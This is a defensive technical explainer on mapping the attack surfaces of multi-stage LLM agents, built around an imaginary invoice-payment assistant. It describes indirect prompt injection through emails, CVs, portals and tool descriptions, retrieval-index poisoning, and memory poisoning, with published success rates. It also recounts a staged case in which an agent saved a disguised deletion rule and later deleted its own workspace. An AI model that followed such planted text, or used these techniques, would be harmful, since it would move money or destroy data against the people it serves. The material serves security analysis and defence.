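# Attack surface enumeration for multi-stage LLM agents: mapping failure modes across the execution graph

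## Agent graphs, attack surfaces and a worked example

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a stretch of text and produces a continuation of it. Companies use LLM agents, which are software built around such a model, to answer customers, write code and process paperwork. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes an agent as a system that prompts a model repeatedly, uses the output to do something, such as calling a function, and feeds the result into the next prompt. Many agents have several parts with separate jobs, and an outsider who gets text into one part may influence what another part does. Attack surface enumeration means listing, for each part, where an outsider's text can get in and what harm it can cause.

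### From one model call to a graph

The simplest LLM application makes a single model call. For example, a program pastes an email and the developer's instructions into a prompt, and the model returns a draft reply. Developers then add a search over company documents, a tool that opens web pages, and a memory that lasts from one run to the next.

Developers also split one call into several. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Building effective agents*, gives the main reason, which is that each call gets an easier task, making the application more accurate but slower. In a chain, each call works on the previous call's output, and ordinary code can check the intermediate results. A router sorts inputs and sends each kind to a prompt written for it. In an evaluator loop, one call produces an answer and another criticises it. Anthropic also warns against splitting calls unnecessarily, since for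 many applications a single call with retrieved documents and a few examples is usually enough.

Engineers often write the result down as a graph. LangChain, which makes the agent-building library LangGraph, defines a workflow by its nodes, which do the work, its edges, which determine what runs next, and a shared state that nodes read and update. A LangChain tutorial breaks a customer-support agent into seven nodes: read the email, classify it, search the documentation, log a bug, draft a reply, hand the draft to a human reviewer, and send it. Some edges are fixed, while others depend on the run. For example, the classifier's output determines whether a message goes to document search, to bug tracking or straight to drafting.

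A security analyst draws a similar diagram, called the execution graph. Each node is a stage (a model call, retrieval step, memory operation, check or tool call) with its own inputs, outputs and permissions. Each edge is a handoff of data or control from one stage to another. The developer's diagram may omit some of these handoffs. LangGraph's edges record the order of execution, but much of the data travels through the shared state, so two nodes with no edge between them can still exchange text. The execution graph has to include those connections too.

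### Why outside text can steer a model

A model's input is a single run of text containing the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any documents the application has fetched. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all of this text.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the two attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into, say, a form field, and a carelessly written program includes it in its own query. Parameterised queries solve this by sending the command and the values separately, so the database engine never runs a value as a command. An LLM has no such separation. In David C's example, a recruiting tool asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to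 approve it. The model may treat that line as part of its instructions.

Developers label the parts of a prompt with delimiters or with tags that mark who is speaking. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. An experiment in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) suggests why. The researchers used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to see which speaker the model associated with each passage of a conversation. When they wrapped the entire conversation, including the model's own reasoning, in user tags, the probes still sorted the passages by writing style, almost as if the tags were absent.

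Better labels would still leave a harder problem, because the same words can be an instruction in one setting and data in another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) illustrates this with an office assistant whose system prompt forbids it to share project details outside the organisation. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, an email is material to report. In a different context, the same email is an instruction to share the details. An invoice is a request to pay a certain sum into a certain account by a certain date. Software that handles invoices is supposed to act on that request, so a filter that removed everything resembling an instruction would remove text the software needs.

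### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is the general name for attacks that exploit this weakness, and David C dates the term to 2022. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer might tell a shop's chatbot to ignore the refund policy.

In indirect prompt injection the attacker never touches the application. Someone places instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if its user or operator had given them. The doctored CV is an example. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, set out this form of attack and demonstrated it on real products, among them Bing's chat service, which then ran on GPT-4. As NIST points out, the victim is in many cases the user: the recruiter did nothing except ask for a score. Nor would reading the CV necessarily have helped, because, as OWASP's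 *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* notes, an injection works on whatever text the model parses, whether or not a person can see it. (OWASP is a non-profit body that publishes guidance on software security.)

How often this works depends on the model and the attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, in settings where the agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) achieved the attacker's goal. This attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since released newer models, and similar competitions continue. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds of one such competition up to August 2026, in which the harms participants try to cause include unintended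 financial transactions.

These percentages average over good and bad attempts by people trying to break the models, so they are not the odds that a given hostile email will work. Even a 0.5% success rate offers little assurance when an attacker can email an inbox as often as they like.

### Entry points, sinks and trust boundaries

NIST's glossary defines an *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. An online shop's attack surface includes its login form and search box. An LLM agent's attack surface also includes the documents and web pages the agent reads, since their text alone can change what it does.

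An entry point is a place where content that an outsider can influence enters the graph, such as a public email address. Such content can also enter midway, when a later stage opens a web page, so this meaning differs from LangChain's, where "entry point" is the first node that runs. A sink is an operation whose misuse does harm, such as a bank transfer, an outgoing message, code execution or a lasting write to memory.

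A trust boundary is a point where content or control passes between parts of a system that warrant different levels of trust. For example, text from an untrusted web page crosses a trust boundary when it enters a prompt. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, regard this as one of two critical boundaries. The other is between the model's output and whatever executes it. They advise engineers to treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" and to validate its output before running it.

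In their example, a user asks a coding assistant to find a popular Python project and set it up. The assistant picks a project whose description file contains an attacker's instruction to download and run a program. The file is the entry point, and its text crosses the first boundary when the assistant adds it to the prompt. If the model then writes the command and the assistant passes it on unchecked, the instruction crosses the second boundary and reaches the command line, which is a sink.

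### The invoice assistant

The example from here on is an imaginary assistant that handles supplier invoices for a mid-sized company. It has eight stages.

| Stage | What it takes in | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N1 Mail intake | Emails and attachments from any sender | Extracts the text |
| N2 Router | The extracted text | Decides whether the message is an invoice, a reminder or something else |
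| N3 Retrieval | The supplier's name and order number | Fetches vendor documents, such as the contract and earlier orders |
| N4 Planner | The invoice, the vendor documents, notes from earlier runs, objections from N7 | Decides what to check and proposes a payment and a reply |
| N5 Portal lookup | The plan, and pages on the supplier's web portal | Looks up the order and the amount due |
| N6 Note-keeper | The results so far | Writes a note about the supplier to memory |
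| N7 Reviewer | The proposed payment and reply, with the supporting material | Approves the proposal or returns it to N4 |
| N8 Payment and reply | The approved proposal | Pays the supplier and sends the reply |

Suppose a paper supplier emails an invoice for €4,200. N1 extracts the text, N2 classifies it as an invoice, and N3 fetches the contract and the last few orders. N4 proposes to pay once the portal confirms the amount. N5 opens the portal and finds the order, and N6 records that this supplier bills at the end of the month. N7 compares the proposal with the contract. If the amounts differ, N7 sends the work back to N4 with an objection, and N4 plans again. If they match, N8 makes the payment and notifies the supplier.

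Seven handoffs connect N1 through N8 in order. Two more connections lead back to N4. One comes from N7 and creates a loop within a single run. The other goes from N6 through memory and links separate runs, so a note that N6 writes in March can shape a payment that N4 plans in June. Memory is therefore a re-entry point, where stored content returns to the graph, including any that an attacker corrupted in an earlier run.

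No person approves an ordinary payment in this design. That makes it riskier than LangChain's tutorial agent, which routes billing matters to a human reviewer. In the invoice assistant, the reviewer at N7 is a model that also reads text from the supplier, either directly or through other stages.

### One stage compared with eight

By comparison, in the single call from the beginning, a model reads one email and drafts a reply for an employee to send. The email is the only entry point, and the model has no tools or memory. An attacker who takes full control of the output gets only a bad draft, and the harm depends on what the employee does with it. Having an employee send the reply offers some protection, but a busy employee may well send a polite note confirming a fraudulent change to a supplier's bank account.

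Outside text can reach the invoice assistant through email, vendor documents that a supplier wrote, and the supplier's portal, and it can return later from memory. The assistant can then make a payment, send a message or save a lasting note without waiting for a person. *Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a model on its own, whose bad output does limited damage until somebody uses it, with a compromised agent, which can do harm without further human input.

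However, the invoice assistant has more power as well as more stages. A single call with access to the bank account and no human check would also be dangerous, and eight stages that ended in a draft for an employee would be much less dangerous. Comparing the two systems therefore does not show how much of the added danger comes from the number of stages.

An analyst can examine the stages one at a time and add up the results if going from one stage to eight only adds ways to do harm. If it multiplies them, a weakness at N3 counts once for every route that leads on from it, and stage-by-stage review will miss combinations in which each step looks harmless.

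Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that agents have a qualitatively different attack surface from earlier LLM applications, partly because risk arises from how the components fit together. The invoice assistant's loop and memory make this plausible, since they give the same text several chances to take effect. But text that enters at N1 must pass through several stages before it reaches the payment at N8. The router may discard it, the planner may leave it out of the plan, and the reviewer may flag what remains.

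In an early study, Zhang and colleagues attacked agents with inputs meant to make them malfunction, for instance by repeating an action endlessly, and caused failure rates above 80% in several scenarios. They found no strong correlation between the number of tools an agent had and how easily it failed. That finding may not apply here, because they counted tools rather than stages and their attacks aimed to stop agents from working, which is easier than getting a particular payment through eight stages.

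## Drawing the graph and marking its trust boundaries

To tell whether an email at N1 could influence a payment at N8, an analyst needs a graph showing every connection between them. The table of eight stages omits much of what an attacker would care about, such as who wrote the vendor documents, which account N5 logs in with, and what N7 reads before it approves a payment. The analyst can add these details in six steps.

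### The procedure

1. List every stage, along with the models, tools, data stores and credentials it uses. Besides its eight stages, the invoice assistant has a vendor-document store, a memory store, a bank connection and a mail account.
2. Draw the data edges and the control edges. A data edge carries text or figures, while a control edge determines which stage runs next. N2 has both, since its label sends a message down the invoice route and the supplier's text travels on with it.
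3. Mark who can write to each input. The invoice assistant has three outside entry points, N1 (any sender), N3 and N5 (suppliers), and one re-entry point, the old notes that N4 reads.
4. Mark what each stage is able to do with its credentials, whatever its job is. If N5 and N8 share one service account, N5 can make payments, even though the developers only meant it to look up orders.
5. Mark the sinks. N8 has two, the payment and the outgoing mail, and N6 has one, the write to memory.
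6. Record the checks that already exist, where they come in the order, and whether ordinary code or a model performs them. The invoice assistant has one, the model at N7.

Putting the sinks and the check on the same drawing shows a flaw. N6 writes its note before N7 reviews the payment, so if N7 rejects a fraudulent invoice, the note about that supplier stays in memory for N4 to read next time.

### Writers and trust boundaries

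Someone other than the expected writer can sometimes write to an input. Of the five kinds of adversary Dehghantanha and Homayoun list, only one deals with the agent directly. The others control content the agent reads, tamper with software it depends on, work inside the company, or have taken over a service the agent uses. For example, N5 normally reads text from the supplier, but if a criminal takes over the supplier's portal, N5 reads the criminal's text over a connection the company has relied on for years.

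What an attacker can achieve depends partly on which inputs they can reach. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo et al., 2026) tested seven agents on 750 tasks such as ordering food and booking travel. Some simulated attackers could only use exposed inputs, some could alter memory or tool results, and some could change the system prompt. Averaged over all tasks, the attacks succeeded 25% to 60% of the time, depending on the agent. Text planted in the agent's surroundings, such as product descriptions, made Claude Haiku 4.5 break a safety rule in 16% of in-store shopping tasks. Four of the seven agents had failure rates above 80% when the attacker controlled tool results or the system prompt.

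Zheng and colleagues classify altering memory as a stronger form of access than writing to an exposed input. In the invoice assistant, a supplier can come close to altering memory by sending an invoice, because N6 turns the contents into a note. The drawing should therefore name the person whose words end up in an input as well as the stage that delivers them.

Once the writers are on the drawing, the analyst can add the trust boundaries. A single line around the company's own servers, with the suppliers outside, is too simple. N1 belongs to the company, but the text it hands to N2 is still the supplier's, and extracting it from an attachment does nothing to make it safe. Boundaries belong on these edges:

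- where outside text enters at N1, N3 and N5
- where N6 writes to memory and where N4 reads from it
- where N8 turns a model's proposal into a payment or a message.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, also treats links between agents as trust boundaries. By that standard, the edge from N7 back to N4 should be marked as one too. If the reviewer quotes a supplier's email in its objection, the supplier's words return to the planner attributed to the reviewer.

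### Connections that diagrams leave out

Shared state, as in LangGraph, can carry text between stages that no arrow connects. If every stage of the invoice assistant reads the same message history, the supplier's email reaches N7 directly. An analyst who drew only the seven main handoffs would wrongly conclude that N2 through N6 each had a chance to drop or alter hostile text first. Shared state also lets an attacker affect more stages. Baek and colleagues point out that a false statement in it can influence agents that never saw the original text.

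The memory link from N6 to N4 is harder to spot because its two ends lie in different runs. An analyst who reads the records of only one run, March or June, will miss it.

Tool descriptions are another source of text. A model can use a tool only if its prompt explains what the tool does, so whoever publishes the tool writes part of the prompt. Baek and colleagues found attacks in the literature that alter these descriptions, including "rug pulls", in which a tool changes after someone has approved it. The invoice assistant's developers wrote all of its tools, so it has no such entry point, but installing a portal tool from another company would add one.

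Failures also create edges. Suppose the supplier's portal returns an error page instead of an order. The supplier controls the page's wording, which N5 may pass to N4 as an explanation of the failure. If N5 retries, the failed attempt may become part of its next prompt. The agents that Zheng and colleagues tested treated altered tool results as authoritative system messages. Those results came from tools with no contact with the outside world, so the agents had more reason to trust them than they would a web page. Even so, an error message seems likely to get less scrutiny than an email, because it appears to come from the system. A retry at N8 may also send a payment twice, if the first attempt went through but returned an error.

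The drawing already shows the loop between N7 and N4, but the analyst should also note how many times it can run. Each pass gives N4 another chance to produce a proposal that N7 will accept and sends N5 back to the portal, where the supplier may have changed the page.

Suppose the company asks an employee to approve payments above €10,000. The employee sees a summary on an approval screen, which N4 probably wrote from the supplier's documents, and clicks a button that releases the money. This gives two edges, one carrying text to the employee and one carrying a decision to N8. If the summary includes the supplier's name and the amount but omits the account number, the employee cannot notice that the account has changed.

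### Graphs from code and graphs from logs

An analyst can build the graph from the program's code and configuration files or from records of past runs. Code is the better source for what could happen because it lists the prompts, tools, data stores and permissions, including ones that no run has used. But where a model chooses the next step, the code shows only the options, not which one it will choose.

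For example, suppose the developers give N4 a currency converter that fetches rates from a website. The code makes the converter available on every invoice, but if all of last month's invoices were in euros, the converter won't appear in the logs. An analyst who read only the logs would miss this new entry point. Reading only the code would reveal the converter, but not when N4 uses it or what kind of text leads N4 to do so.

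Logs also record events better than reasons. A log may show that N4 requested a portal lookup but not whether the invoice, a vendor document or an old note prompted the request. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, dealt with this in OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run tools and send email. They took the graph's fixed parts from code and configuration and the events from logs, and added their own recording points to capture how the program assembled each prompt. They warn that a framework with only coarse logs will yield an incomplete graph.

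Some systems also change their structure as they run. Baek and colleagues describe designs in which the participating agents, their roles and the links between them change with the task. For such a system, the analyst needs one graph showing the range of permitted arrangements and others showing the arrangements that actually occurred.

For the invoice assistant, it makes sense to merge the two sources into one graph, with solid lines for edges seen in the logs and dashed lines for edges that only the code permits. The dashed lines should stay because an attacker may use a route that ordinary invoices do not take. If a dashed edge has no known purpose, the developers may be able to remove the permission behind it. An edge that appears in the logs but not in the code needs an explanation, such as a plugin that somebody installed later. Tools such as AgentLens can extract part of a graph automatically.

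### Agent-BOM as a format

Li and colleagues call their format Agent-BOM, after the bill of materials that lists the components of a piece of software. They define the graph of a system S as

B_S = (A, V, E, α)

where A is the set of agents, V the set of nodes, E the set of directed edges between nodes, and α a function that attaches attributes to nodes and edges.

The nodes fall into two layers. The static layer holds what exists before a run, such as models, prompts, tools, code and long-term memory. The runtime layer holds what a run produces: outside content, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and observations. These layers are more detailed than the execution graph because a single stage such as N4 becomes several runtime nodes. An analyst can therefore record that a note entered N4's context but did not affect its decision.

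Edges come in four families. They record what an agent consists of, how one runtime state leads to another, when a runtime state uses something from the static layer, and what passes between agents. The attributes then supply the security information, including where content came from, how far to trust it, and whether anyone confirmed an action. Part of the route from the March note to the June payment would look like this:

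| From | Edge | To | Attributes to record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N6's action, March | `writes_to` | Memory store | Source: the supplier's email. Trust level: low |
| N4's context, June | `reads_from` | Memory store | The same source and trust level |
| N4's context, June | `influences` | N4's decision | Basis: the March note |
| N8's action, June | `invokes` | Payment tool | Where the account number came from. Confirmation: N7 only |

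The `reads_from` edge points from the reader to the store, but text moves from the store to the reader. An analyst tracing where hostile text can go will stop at the memory store unless they follow `reads_from` edges backwards.

The format has no special edge for a retry or an approval screen. An analyst can record a retry as another transition between runtime states, but an approval appears only as a confirmation status, which doesn't show what the approver saw. For the €10,000 approvals, the analyst would do better to add the employee as a separate node.

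Li and colleagues tested Agent-BOM on four attack scenarios in OpenClaw, with GPT-5 as the model. In one, the attacker disguised a deletion command as a maintenance rule and got the agent to save it to memory. In a later session, the agent retrieved the rule and deleted its own workspace. The graph linked the deletion to the earlier memory write, and the memory write to the attacker's outside message. The cases show that the format can represent an attack that spans sessions. But the researchers staged all four attacks and knew what to look for, so the results don't show how often an analyst would find an unknown attack or raise a false alarm.

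### The trusted computing base

A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts where an attacker who controls any one can defeat all protection. For LLM agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the model's weights and system prompt, the machinery that runs tool calls and enforces limits on them, the storage for passwords and keys, and the stores and indexing software for the organisation's own documents. They exclude user input, outside content and tool output.

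The vendor-document store at N3 falls on both sides of the trust boundary. N4 and N7 rely on its contracts to judge whether an invoice is genuine, which puts the store in the trusted base. But suppliers wrote some of its documents, which makes those outside content. The company could split the store in two, with one part for signed contracts that its own staff filed and the other for everything that suppliers sent.

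N7 is a bigger worry. It is the only check on an ordinary payment, so by definition it belongs in the trusted base, yet Dehghantanha and Homayoun assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. A company that cannot trust N7 needs another check before the payment, such as ordinary code that compares the account number with the one on file.

Li and colleagues assume that attackers cannot alter the model service, the operating system, the sandboxes in which tools run, or the software that collects the logs. The last assumption is especially important to an analyst who builds a graph from logs, because an attacker who can delete log entries can remove edges from the graph.

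### The worksheet

The drawing gives the stages and connections, and a worksheet records what can go wrong at each. A row covers one failure mode at one stage, with one source of input, so a stage with several inputs needs several rows. N4, for example, needs at least four, since each of its four inputs has a different writer. These are some rows for the invoice assistant:

| Stage | Who controls the input | Failure mode | Immediate effect | Next stage reached | Existing control |
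| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N1 Mail intake | Any sender | Extracts hidden text along with the visible invoice | Instructions that no employee saw enter the run | N2 | None |
| N3 Retrieval | Suppliers who wrote vendor documents | Returns a doctored document as the company's reference copy | Later comparisons use false terms | N4, and N7 through shared state | None |
| N4 Planner | The supplier behind an old note | Takes a false note for company policy | The plan leaves out a check | N5 | N7 |
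| N5 Portal lookup | The supplier, or whoever controls its portal | Accepts a claim on the page as confirmation of an order | A false amount looks verified | N6, and N7 through shared state | N7's comparison with the contract |
| N6 Note-keeper | Everyone who wrote text earlier in the run | Records a supplier's claim as a fact | A false note remains in memory | N4 in a later run | None, since N7 runs afterwards |
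| N8 Payment and reply | N4, which proposes the account and amount | Pays an account that nobody verified | Money leaves the company | None | N7 |

The last column should list only existing checks that are relevant to the failure in that row. N2 sorts messages by type and would still classify a fraudulent invoice as an invoice, so it is not a control against hidden text. N7 is the only control in the table. Its comparison with the contract at N5 also depends on N3, so a doctored vendor document would weaken the only check on a false portal page. An analyst who filled in each row separately could easily miss this dependency.

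### Published lists that help fill it in

Security teams can use several published lists of threats, each organised differently. STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, has six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst asks whether each kind could occur at each part of the graph. For example, a sender could pose as a known supplier at N1 (spoofing), and a reply could reveal another supplier's prices at N8 (information disclosure).

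IriusRisk, which sells threat-modelling software, considers STRIDE useful but says it misses problems specific to agents, such as data poisoning and misaligned autonomy. Some attacks on agents do fit STRIDE's categories: a doctored vendor document is a form of tampering, and a supplier whose email triggers an unauthorised payment has elevated their privileges. But STRIDE contains no reminder that ordinary prose can cause either problem, and an analyst new to agents may need one.

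The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications does contain that reminder. OWASP (2025) released it in December after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors, and the current version is the OWASP edition for 2026. It organises threats by type of risk:

- agent goal hijack
- tool misuse and exploitation
- identity and privilege abuse
- agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
- unexpected code execution
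- memory and context poisoning
- insecure inter-agent communication
- cascading failures
- human-agent trust exploitation
- rogue agents.

The categories help with the failure-mode column, but they overlap. Li and colleagues observe that some describe where an attack enters, some the part it affects, and some its result. Their deletion attack counts as memory poisoning when the agent saves the rule and as tool misuse when the agent acts on it, so an analyst who counted labels would record the same attack twice.

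The American non-profit research organisation MITRE publishes ATLAS, which organises attacks by tactic (what an attacker is trying to achieve at that point) and technique (how). N6's row, for instance, matches the technique "AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory". ATLAS also lists mitigations, which suggest controls to look for. Since October 2025 it has graded the evidence for each technique (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. An analyst can use these grades to decide which rows to deal with first and to avoid treating every published threat as equally well tested, since most of the attack experiments that Baek and colleagues reviewed were on single agents.

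ATLAS changes quickly. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 66 techniques for October 2025 and 84 for version 5.1.0 a month later, and dates version 5.4.0 to February 2026. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports further updates in April and a move to monthly releases. EC-Council, a security certification body, counts 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques. A worksheet that cites ATLAS should therefore give the release as well as the technique.

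*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced MAESTRO, which organises threats by seven layers of an agent system, from the underlying model to the wider ecosystem of agents. It is most useful for finding rows that the drawing lacks. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* applies it to a flight-booking agent and gives a shortage of computing resources as the threat to the model layer. The invoice assistant's drawing has no box for the company that hosts its model, so an analyst working only from the eight stages might never ask what happens when that service fails.

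The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released in June for open peer review, has ten layers. They follow the architecture in the Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), where layers 1–3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge, layers 4–7 cover agency, environment and execution, and layers 8–10 cover governance and accountability. Much of the practical guidance, including Leath and Huang's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (2026), still uses the old numbering, so "Layer 7" in a worksheet could mean different things to different readers.

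None of these lists can fill in the column for the next stage reached, because that depends on how a particular system fits together. Baek and colleagues' more detailed scheme can't fill it in either. It labels each threat by the part it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates and the kind of system in which researchers have tested it, but does not record the order of events. MITRE (2026) added that order in its investigation of OpenClaw. Its team matched the attacks to ATLAS techniques and then drew how each attack unfolded, which let them identify the techniques that attackers depended on.

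## Stages that read, retrieve and remember

N1, N3, N5 and N6 bring text into the invoice assistant or keep it for later runs. None of these stages is meant to pay anyone, but N4 uses their text to plan payments and N7 uses it to review them.

### Mail and file intake

N1 receives an email with its attachments and passes plain text to N2. That text can differ from the formatted page an employee sees when opening the same invoice. A PDF contains characters and instructions for drawing them. Extraction software usually collects the characters and ignores how they would look, so white letters on a white background, letters too small to read and letters beyond the edge of the page can all come out as ordinary text. An email can also contain both a formatted and a plain version of its body. If the mail program displays the formatted version and N1 reads the plain one, the sender can show the employee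 one invoice and give the model another.

N1 also discards the text's colours, sizes and positions, so no later stage can detect that a line was invisible. A check for hidden text therefore has to run in N1, while the original file is still available. For example, N1 could render the page as an image, run character recognition on it and compare the result with the extracted text. Words that appear only in the extracted text are suspicious, though many harmless newsletters also hide a line of text for mail programs to show as a preview.

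Visible text can mislead N1 too. A reply usually quotes earlier messages, and the sender can edit a quotation or invent one. Suppose the paper supplier's email quotes an invented message in which the company's finance director agrees to a new bank account. If N1 passes on the whole thread as one block, N4 may treat the invented message as company correspondence. N1 could instead attribute everything in the email to its actual sender and compare any quoted company messages with the company's sent mail.

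### Retrieval

Fetching documents and adding them to a model's prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The program usually divides the documents into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It stores the embeddings in an index. When a query arrives, the program converts it in the same way and returns the passages with the most similar embeddings, often five or ten. N3's query contains a supplier's name and an order number. The retrieved documents go to N4 and, through shared state, to N7.

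An attacker can poison the index by adding or altering a document, which then sits unused until a query matches it. A supplier could do this just by sending the company a false price list to keep on file.

An attacker can steer the ranking without access to the index. The order number in N3's query comes from the email, so a sender who quotes an old order may cause N3 to fetch an expired contract with higher prices. The contract is genuine, so a search of the index for tampering would find nothing wrong.

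Even without an attacker, retrieval can also return documents that the recipient of the reply is not allowed to see. N3 searches every supplier's files, and if two suppliers have similar names, one supplier's price list may end up in the prompt for the other's invoice. N8 might then quote those prices in its reply. Checking employees' permissions would not prevent this, since finance staff are allowed to read every contract. The search has to filter documents by the recipient's permissions instead.

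Much of the research on index poisoning builds on PoisonedRAG (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which added five false passages to the index for each targeted question. One part of each passage made it match the question, and the other supported a false answer. Since the system retrieved only five passages, all of them could be false. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across several models and question sets.

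Later attacks needed only a single false passage. One of these attacks, CorruptRAG, succeeded 95% to 97% of the time on a standard set of factual questions. Its passages gave a false answer and described sources with the correct answer as outdated.

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) tests whether a system's design affects how often it gives a false answer planted in its index. It compares four systems that all use GPT-5-mini. The index held 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, plus one false passage for each of the 921 questions. The table shows how often each system gave the false answer, counting only questions where it retrieved the false passage and had answered correctly without it.

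| System | Plain false passage | CorruptRAG passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model call that reads ten passages | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent that chooses its own searches | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Ten agents that read one passage each and debate | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive system that searches about 2,600 passages with code | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The recursive system did best, but its design may not be the only reason, since it had many more honest passages to set against the false one. The debating agents failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions even with no false passage in the index. Korn notes that his version of that system differs from the original, which may explain some of these failures.

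A false passage succeeds only if the system retrieves it and the model then gives the false answer. The single-call system retrieved plain false passages for about 61.5% of questions and gave the false answer in 52.1% of those cases. The product of these rates is 32%, close to the 32.8% that Korn measured over all questions. With CorruptRAG, the rates rose to about 100% and 83%. In three of the four systems, persuasive wording contributed more to CorruptRAG's advantage than better retrieval did.

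A false passage can succeed without ranking first. *ToxicRAG* (2026), which also used one false document per question, found that the attacks that succeeded most often did not always have the highest-ranking documents. The experiments covered only small models and 100 questions per dataset, but they suggest that inspecting only the top result at N3 would be a weak check.

The invoice assistant may be easier to fool than Korn's systems. He kept only questions for which the search returned a correct passage in its top ten results, so honest evidence was always available. He also regards a single false passage as the realistic test, which makes sense for an encyclopedia. But a supplier probably wrote most of the documents in its file, and the signed contract may be the only one the company can rely on. If N3 returns five documents about that supplier, four could contain the same false account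 number. That would be closer to PoisonedRAG's experiment than to Korn's.

### Tool results

N5 takes the plan from N4, logs in to the supplier's portal, and sends the order and the amount due to N6 and N7. The portal page can contain false information, such as a wrong amount, or an instruction that N5's model follows, such as a request to enter company data in a form.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) attributes such failures to "principal trust inversion". An agent should give most weight to its developer, then to the company running it, then to the user, and least to text from its surroundings. In practice, programs often add tool results to the prompt without indicating how much the model should trust them. Chu reviewed 116 papers and concluded that every attack on tool use they described had this cause. He classified the papers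 alone, so someone else might have classified some differently.

Knowing which tool produced a result does not show that the result is true. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), a design for tracking where an agent's memories come from, places the output of sandboxed or audited tools in a middle category of trust. A program can prove that N5's portal tool returned a certain amount, but not that the amount is correct, because the supplier chose it.

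The company could have ordinary code extract only the order number and amount from the page, so that most instructions on the page would never reach a model. A false amount would still get through, and comparing it with the invoice might not help, since the supplier produced both. The portal lookup catches an impostor who can send email but has no access to the portal. To catch a dishonest supplier, or a criminal who has taken over the portal, N5 would need to compare the amount with the company's own purchase order.

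### Tool descriptions

Tool descriptions are part of the prompt, so a harmful description can influence an agent that never calls the tool. Many agents get tools from outside providers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Chu warns that a malicious provider could hide instructions in the descriptions to extract sensitive data.

Even an honest tool description can help an attacker. In an experiment in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026), a memory tool's description included an instruction to save company rules and compliance requirements. The attacker's document looked like a compliance memorandum, so agents that saved it were using the tool as its developer intended. Leong also found that removing a tool from the list could change what a model did, even though the model had never called that tool.

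The analyst should therefore read even the descriptions that the invoice assistant's own developers wrote, particularly the one that specifies what N6 should save. If that description includes "supplier payment rules", a supplier can get N6 to save a request by phrasing it as a rule.

### Four operations on memory

A stored instruction can outlast its session because the program discards the prompt when a run ends but keeps N6's note. Blocking the sender in April would not have removed the March note, and when N4 reads it in June, it looks like the company's own record.

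Searching the logs for something unusual may not help either because, as Chu points out, the write and the later read both look normal. An analyst has to look at four operations: writing an entry, reading it back, consolidating several entries into one, and sharing entries with other users or agents.

The writing stage, N6, determines what is kept after the run. It condenses the results so far into a short note, which may drop or preserve a hostile instruction. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the harmful instruction entered memory in 97–100% of attempts when agents saved text directly, and in 61–64% when they summarised it first. But every instruction that survived the summary went on to affect the agent's behaviour.

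Reading puts stored entries back into a prompt, usually those most relevant to the current task. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether legitimate entries protect against malicious ones. Xu and colleagues stored 100 legitimate records alongside one malicious record, and the attack still succeeded in 91.7% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for an agent that looks up hospital records. The attacker, an ordinary user, planted entries that redirected queries about one patient to another patient's data. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% with Llama-3.1-8B. Adding six legitimate records reduced the rates to 6.67% and 0%.

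The results may differ because of what the honest records were about. In the hospital experiment, two of the six records concerned the patient under attack, and the agent retrieved only three records at a time, so those two competed directly with the planted ones. A general instruction about which tool to use competes with fewer honest records. The hospital experiment used one pair of patients and older models, so it doesn't show that a full memory is generally safer. For the invoice assistant, correct notes about the paper supplier's bank account might limit the effect of a false one, but notes about other suppliers probably wouldn't.

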